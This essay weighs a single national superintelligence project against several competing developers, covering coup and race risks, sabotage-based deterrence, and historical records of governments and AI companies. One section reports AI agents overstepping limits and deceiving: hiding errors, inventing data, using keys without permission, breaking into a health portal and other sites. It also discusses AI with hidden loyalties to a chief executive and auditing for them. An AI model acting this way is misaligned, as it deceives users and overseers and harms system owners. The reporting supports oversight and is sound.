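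Davidson and colleagues want governments to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks. If a government does build one, they recommend that legislators, courts and ideally allied countries oversee it, that several organisations sell access to its models, and that no individual control enough military AI to stage a coup. The last rule would be useful with any number of projects, because Davidson and colleagues also see a serious risk when several companies have similar abilities.

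It is unclear how well such rules would work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a lone project would share its AI because a policy required it, whereas competing companies share theirs to stay in business. A powerful leader could cancel the policy more easily than end the competition.

### A company that outgrows the state

Keeping several companies does not guarantee that they stay equal. The AI researcher Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. Once AI does most AI research, a lead of a few months could matter far more. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates this research, better software alone produces as much progress as three years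 did before. In that case, a company four months behind would face a gap like the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

Cotra describes two ways the leading company could use this position. It could sell its AI to everyone, so that the police and armed forces relied on it for protection from other AI, including the company's own. She writes that if the AI were loyal to the chief executive, the government would in effect be full of foreign double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and quickly develop weapons that threatened the US military.

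A company could also become more powerful than the state without breaking any law, a possibility that Davidson and colleagues mention but do not examine in detail. If its AI workers let it grow faster than the rest of the economy for long enough, it could own most of the country's resources. Suppose a company starts with 1% of national output and doubles its output every year while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. It would produce half of national output in about seven years. If it grew by 30% a year instead, this would take about 20 years.

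A government would have time to tax or break up such a company, though antitrust cases often take years and American law allows some monopolies. For now the government is clearly stronger. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. But the government could lose that power if officials came to depend on a company's AI for their own security.

Trying to keep companies level is also risky. Cotra warns that a closer race leaves less time for alignment work, and the race model gives the same result. A large lead lets a developer be careful, but also lets it dominate everyone else. Regulators who want to prevent both dangers therefore have to limit how the leader uses its advantage, rather than simply remove it.

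Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Selling every internal model would stop a company from hoarding its best AI, but it would give criminals dangerous hacking abilities. Forethought suggests a milder rule, requiring the leading company to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing as its best one. That would keep competitors close behind without giving them the newest model, but foreign spies could steal powerful AI more easily.

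### The case against a Western merger

Forethought also considers how a merger of all Western developers would affect racing and security. Competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine one another's products and publish safety research to look responsible. Regulation could slow the race between Western companies without merging them.

It is unclear whether one project would be more secure than several. One project would have fewer systems to defend and could expect more help from the government. But spies would have more reason to attack it, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect.

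Forethought concludes that a merger is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate so much power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. The conclusion depends heavily on its view that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. If that is right, a merger could reduce the risk by less than ten percentage points, and even a modest increase in the chance of a coup would outweigh the gain. Someone who thinks that racing companies have a 50% chance of losing control of AI could accept the same evidence about coups and still support a merger.

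### Foreign competitors

Merging the American companies would not end the race, because China's companies would still be competing. Suppose five companies in the two countries compete, with e at 0.5. On the earlier assumptions, the average chance of disaster is 67%. If they merge into two national projects and hostility between the two governments raises e to 1, the chance is still about 67%, because the greater hostility roughly cancels the benefit of having fewer competitors.

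A national project could also increase the American lead by pooling the companies' chips, which would allow the project to slow down later. But China might then pool its own. Forethought adds that politicians who had created the project to beat China would find it harder to approve a pause, even with a large lead.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If so, an American project would threaten China's survival, because it could make China's nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent. China would have a reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeded.

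The United States could avoid that danger in only three ways:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The project might stay secret. This is unlikely, because it would need huge data centres, large amounts of electricity and many researchers.
- China might expect to win. But then the race would be close, and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

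If poor security let Chinese spies steal the project's research, China would have less reason to attack, but the United States would lose its lead. Katzke and Futerman add that only very rapid progress could give one country such an advantage, and that rapid progress is also the hardest to control. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China.

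The paper's argument is strong against anyone who accepts both assumptions. It is weaker against someone who expects gradual progress and only wants the United States to stay somewhat ahead, which the paper treats as a different goal. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so they would have less reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman call the contest a "trust dilemma", in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does too. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If inspections cut the 20% to 5%, holding back would become the safer choice. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could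 lead countries to a moratorium.

An agreement not to build superintelligence works only if each country would rather nobody had it than be the only one to have it. A government confident that it could control superintelligence might prefer to build it first, and inspections alone would not then persuade it to hold back.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of attack could itself prevent a race. They oppose a US Manhattan Project for superintelligence because satellites could easily see it and missiles could destroy it. Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, which published the MisAnthropic Statement, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

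They expect any country that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence to find its project sabotaged. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the balance that discourages countries with nuclear weapons from attacking one another. The attacker could choose from several steps of increasing severity:

1. Spy on the developer's staff and computers.
2. Secretly damage training, for example by corrupting data or causing chips to fail.
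3. Openly hack data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Bomb the data centres or power stations.
5. Threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers could not easily protect themselves. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and an underground one can take three to five times as long to build. To keep the balance stable, they want governments to explain in advance what would provoke each response, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. Unlike a voluntary moratorium, this arrangement would not depend on trust, because each country could stop the other by force.

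In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) agree that mutual deterrence would slow both countries, whereas a race would speed them up. But they expect important projects to become much better at resisting cyberattacks. If hacking and other sabotage stopped working, governments would have to rely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) raise further doubts in a later paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction would be even less likely to act. But they also think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw that a rival's AI was improving itself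 very quickly.

Deterrence could therefore fail because a country might ignore a threat until it was too late, or attack a project that was not dangerous. These mistakes are harder to avoid than in nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is an obvious signal. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. If a decisive jump in ability took only four months, as Davidson thinks possible, an opponent would have to notice it, understand it and respond in that time.

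Countries that relied on the threat of sabotage to deter their rivals might want each rival to have only one project, even though that would make a coup there more likely. A single national project in a remote place is easier for foreign governments to watch and, if necessary, disable. Several companies using commercial data centres around the world would be harder to stop, and attacking them would interrupt services that many people use.

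A national project might also start the race it was meant to win. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States would gain little by merging its AI companies to beat China and could lose a chance to avoid a race.

### What evidence would decide it

Researchers could test whether auditors can find hidden loyalties in an AI model. One team would secretly train a model to favour one person, and other teams would try to detect the loyalty, some with full access to the training data and some with only the finished model. The auditors should use weaker AI than the team they are checking, because outsiders would have weaker AI than a lone project. If auditors usually succeeded even then, a single project would be much less dangerous. If they failed, governments would have a strong reason to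 keep several suppliers.

Companies could publish what share of their research is done by AI and how far their internal models are ahead of competitors'. If the leader's advantage grew as AI took over more research, there might soon be only one frontier project in practice. Governments would then need to prepare rules for a dominant developer, whether or not they wanted a national project.

The case for merging would be weaker if laws could slow every company. Voluntary restraint has not been encouraging so far, since Google kept releasing models while Anthropic delayed its next one. A legal waiting period would be a better test. If companies obeyed it and used the time to fix problems, a merger would add little safety.

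It would also help to know how China would respond to a merger. Nobody can find this out in advance, but smaller American steps, such as pooling some companies' chips, might show whether China copies them.

No experiment can yet show how likely even a careful developer is to lose control of a superintelligence. If the risk stayed high no matter how much time the developer took, merging the projects would help only if the people running the combined project were willing to stop. They would have spent a great deal trying to build superintelligence and might not want to stop.

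While this evidence is missing, keeping several projects has the practical advantage that a government can merge them later, whereas it may be unable to break up a single project that has already become more powerful than the state. This advantage would disappear if AI began improving itself too quickly for a merger to happen in time, so governments that keep several projects should decide beforehand what would make them step in.

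## What the record of governments and companies shows

The choice between one AI project and several depends partly on who would run them. Aschenbrenner trusts the state because laws, courts and elections have restrained armies for centuries, while Thierer expects officials to choose badly and slow progress. No government or company has managed a superintelligence, but both have handled dangerous technology, and four tests apply to all of them:

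- **Competence.** Did the organisation achieve its aim without harming people along the way?
- **Security.** Did it keep dangerous knowledge and tools from thieves and rivals?
- **Restraint.** Did it hold back when it could have gone further?
- **Correction.** Did it find, admit and repair its mistakes, or did someone have to force it?

### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project is the best evidence for government competence. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and his teams tested a bomb in July 1945. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people. The army directed the work, but private companies did much of it, and DuPont built and ran the reactors that made the plutonium. The scientists also took the worst case seriously enough to calculate whether an explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not.

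The Manhattan Project's security was much worse, even though the army censored mail and told most workers only what their own jobs required. At least three people at the Los Alamos laboratory passed secrets to the Soviet Union. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, described the plutonium bomb in detail, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Fuchs confessed only in 1950, after American codebreakers had read wartime Soviet messages. A similar leak from an AI project could do more damage. The Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium, but someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only computers to run it.

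The project also continued after its original purpose had disappeared. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have resigned for that reason. In June 1945 a group in Chicago led by James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Officials rejected this and dropped two bombs on Japanese cities. Many people still defend that decision as a way to end the war. But this history gives little reason to expect that a national AI project begun to beat China would pause if China turned out not to be racing.

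Officials did not warn or evacuate the families who lived near the test site in New Mexico. In 1990 Congress created compensation for some people exposed to fallout from nuclear tests, but did not include those families until 2025.

### Civilian control

After the Second World War, scientists campaigned against a bill that would have let military officers lead the American atomic programme. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge. The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and a joint committee of Congress oversaw them. The act also gave the government a monopoly on fissile material and the plants that produced it, and made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone created it.

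In 1954 Congress kept nuclear weapons in government hands but let companies build and run reactors under licence, much as some opponents of nationalisation propose for AI. American commercial reactors have a good safety record. Most studies found that their worst accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, had no detectable effect on public health. The Soviet state ran the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, killing about 30 workers and firefighters within months and spreading fallout across Europe. But France's reactors also have a good record, and the state has owned most or all of the company that runs them.

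The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress took 20 years to move regulation to a separate agency. A government that held shares in AI companies while regulating them would have a similar conflict of interest. Civilian control did not stop the US nuclear arsenal from growing from 13 weapons in 1947 to about 31,000 in 1967.

The human radiation experiments are the strongest evidence against relying on civilian control alone. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project, and then for the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body handles it. Only one patient's file contains evidence of consent. In April 1947 a commission official wrote that documents about human experiments should stay secret if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

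A presidential committee later counted about 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974, though most used doses so low that harm was unlikely. A congressional report described some of them in 1986, but they attracted little attention until the journalist Eileen Welsome named plutonium patients in 1993. President Clinton apologised in 1995. The commission had civilian leaders, a governing statute and oversight from a congressional committee, but secrecy kept the patients' families and the courts from learning what it had done.

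### Two biological weapons programmes

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it, and the military destroyed its stocks. The decision was easier than giving up nuclear weapons would have been, because his advisers doubted that biological weapons had much military use. Even so, it is one of the clearest cases of a government abandoning a whole class of weapons.

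The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then expanded its programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Western governments learned the programme's true size mainly from scientists who defected, because the treaty did not provide for inspections.

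Both programmes belonged to a state, so ownership cannot explain why the American one ended and the Soviet one grew. American officials had to answer to journalists and members of Congress, who had been asking about such weapons since thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah in 1968. Soviet officials faced no comparable questions at home.

### The surveillance exposed in 2013

From 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, showing who called whom, when and for how long. A secret court approved the programme from 2006. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told senators that the agency did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents that showed otherwise.

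The programme failed all four tests. A federal oversight board found no threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. One contractor copied a huge number of secret files. The agency kept collecting until others stopped it. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress voted to end it weeks later. Officials had treated the programme as lawful for about 12 years before the public learned of it, and correcting it took another two. The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term relies on the same kind of official judgement about what is lawful, which a court may overturn years later.

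The NSA also lost control of its own weapons. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools the agency had developed. Attackers used one of them that year in WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted hospitals across England.

### Government systems in 2026

Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems, "not in weeks but in hours". He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and Cyber Command. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, an Associated Press report, quotes Warner and reports that the NSA declined to comment. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the official page for the hearing, lists four witnesses, none from the NSA. Miotti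 wrote in Persuasion that Rudd had "confirmed" the claim, but the Associated Press attributes it only to Warner.

Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, so he was in a position to know. But an unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model found certain vulnerabilities within hours but did not necessarily exploit them in that time. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that the government was testing its own defences. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, said it was a mistake not to add caveats.

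The evidence that Mythos quickly found flaws in secret systems is therefore good, but the evidence that it took control of them is weak. The flaws reflect the model's skill as much as the government's carelessness, since Anthropic says Mythos also found 23,000 potential flaws in about 1,000 publicly available software projects. The government was sensible to test its own networks, but later that month parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026).

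### OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its board kept control when the company started raising money from investors. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not to shareholders. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors left. A law firm's review later found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

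The directors handled the dismissal badly, since they gave no detailed explanation and had not secured the staff's support. But better preparation might not have been enough, because a board's legal power to remove a chief executive has little effect if the employees can leave to work for an investor who will pay them.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the company. It reversed this plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the structure it completed that October, the nonprofit owns about 26% of the company and appoints its directors. The attorneys general also obtained a condition that directors put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in safety decisions. The nonprofit and the company had mostly the same board members at the time, which weakens the check. Still, state officials used ordinary charity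 and company law to secure a protection that the company had planned to weaken.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lets people with no financial stake in the company choose some of its directors, and eventually a majority. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust has not publicly faced a test like the one OpenAI's board failed.

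### AI agents that exceeded their instructions

In September 2026 OpenAI published six cases in which its models had misbehaved, mostly during development and testing. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that during its development, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself hidden notes with instructions to conceal errors from users and invent missing data. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that used access keys without permission after finding them online, failed to get the earnings figures it wanted and made them up. Another model correctly answered a question about the sizes of lakes, then uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source.

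OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these cases, and for saying that the industry had not solved alignment well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. But it has often been slow to find or admit more serious ones. It learned of the break-in at Hugging Face only weeks later, when Hugging Face told it. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and chose not to say so until Reuters reported it. OpenAI said the wiki case was not a security incident.

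By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases. It rated two of the latest four "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, reports that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the SEC, the financial regulator, without OpenAI noticing. Görgen also cites a New York Times report that employees had warned managers about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that managers said the tests had to keep to the release schedule.

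The best-documented case took place in Australia. In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to find figures on public spending on medicines. When the agent could not get them from a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurer, it gained unauthorised access to the systems behind the portal. It saw internal file names and unpublished aggregate statistics, but no personal data. Most reports date the breach to June, but KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July.

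OpenAI discovered the breach in August and reported it on 10 September by email to a public mailbox. It said it had spent the intervening time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Days later it left the breach out of its list of six cases. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay and how OpenAI had reported the breach unacceptable, and set up an inquiry that will consider criminal charges.

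The Australian government had failed too. Its systems had not detected the breach, and the inquiry will also examine that failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, admitted that the data had not been behind "a particularly high fence". Services Australia, which runs Medicare, is also slow to report its own breaches. Auditors found it had notified the privacy regulator of 117 out of 165 breaches at least 50 days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

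OpenAI took 10 to 40 days to report the intrusion, depending on when in August it found out. The comparison is imperfect because the agency was reporting breaches of data it held, whereas OpenAI had more reason to hurry, since its own agent had broken into someone else's system.

Public counts of such incidents are weak evidence of which company's models behave worst. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's own reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, but Anthropic may simply have described more of its incidents. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

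### Models that companies withheld

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from general release because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. It gave access to more than 40 organisations so that they could repair their systems, which meant that a private company was in effect deciding who could defend themselves first. CISA, the federal agency that defends American infrastructure from cyberattacks, was not among them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do.

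Outsiders gained access to the model that same month. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location using leaked information about the company's past practices. They had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems, according to The Next Web. The company had shown restraint, but its security was not good enough to make that fully effective.

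Withholding Mythos probably gave defenders some time, though it is hard to say how much. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists told the government in June that Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic had released a limited version, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, a few days before the export controls led the company to withdraw it. Researchers also accused Anthropic of misleading users with hidden safeguards against distillation (training one model on another's output). Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*.

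OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, shortly before its planned October release, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. No law required the decision, which cost OpenAI some sales in a close race. The sacrifice was short-lived, since the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

### Comparing the two records

| Case | Competence | Security | Restraint | Correction |
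|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Built a bomb in under three years | Spies passed on the design | Continued after the German threat had gone | Compensation near the test site took 80 years |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Ran a large programme, with abusive experiments | Secrecy also hid the abuses | Arsenal grew enormously | New regulator after 20 years; apology after almost 50 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Large programme, fatal leak | Hid most of it until scientists defected | Expanded after signing a ban | Admitted the leak after 13 years |
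| NSA phone records | Little proven benefit | A contractor copied the files | Continued until others ended it | Two years after exposure |
| OpenAI | Strong models, poor monitoring | Agents broke out of tests | Shelved one model | Weeks to months, often after outsiders spoke up |
| Anthropic | Strong models that also misbehave | Outsiders reached Mythos | Withheld Mythos, but weakened its pledge | Quick apology for hidden safeguards |

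Security is poor in almost every row, under both government and company ownership. Governments can call on counterintelligence agencies that companies lack, but those agencies did not stop Fuchs or Snowden.

Companies seem to do much better at correction, but the comparison is unfair to governments because any AI incidents that companies will hide for decades are still unknown. Every case from 2026 that is known as of December came to light within months, because there has been no time for a longer delay. Companies look worse in older industries. Tobacco firms publicly denied for decades that smoking caused cancer, long after their own researchers had evidence that it did.

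State secrecy distorts the record. Governments can classify their failures, so the known ones may be only a small part of the total. They can also classify successes, such as a theft they prevented. The AI companies are young and have never fought a war or held a weapon that could destroy a city. All these cases are famous because something went wrong or nearly did, so they cannot show how often governments or companies fail.

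### Ownership or law

Ownership explains little of the difference between good and bad outcomes. Governments owned both the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, and the reactors both at Chernobyl and in France, yet the outcomes differed. Civilian control under law explains more, but the Atomic Energy Commission and the NSA had failures despite having civilian overseers and statutes.

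In most of the cases that ended better, outsiders could find out what was happening and someone with legal power could act on it. Courts and Congress ended the phone records programme after Snowden exposed it. Two attorneys general changed OpenAI's restructuring because the company had to satisfy them and the process was public. By contrast, Hugging Face and Transluce discovered what OpenAI's agents had done, but no regulator had clear authority to make the company change how it tests its agents.

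Nixon's decision and the withholding of Mythos are exceptions, because nobody compelled either. Leaders sometimes choose restraint, but a successor or a change in the competition can undo it, as Anthropic's weakened pledge shows.

Current American arrangements give outsiders little information or power. Under the White House accord, auditors report to each company's board, and their findings do not have to go to any public authority. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued in Fortune (2026) that the administration's insistence that it is not regulating AI has become an excuse for vague rules, and that it enforces those rules more harshly against organisations it dislikes.

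The libertarian magazine Reason concludes that no person, company or government can safeguard liberty indefinitely. Its *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* supports Snowden's call for computer systems that cannot violate people's rights, and also calls for developers to train AI to respect liberty. Encryption can protect private messages in this way because it works even if its maker is dishonest. But a model's values depend on whoever trains it, so outsiders would still need a way to check the developer.

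Any superintelligence project, whoever owned it, would have good reason to keep its weights secret, but it would not need the same secrecy about its accidents. The commission's 1947 instruction shows how easily officials can extend one kind of secrecy to the other. A law could protect weights and training methods while requiring the project to report harm, thefts and loss of control to an outside body with power to intervene. At OpenAI, any employee can now propose that the company disclose an incident, but the company's own technical staff decide whether to make it public.
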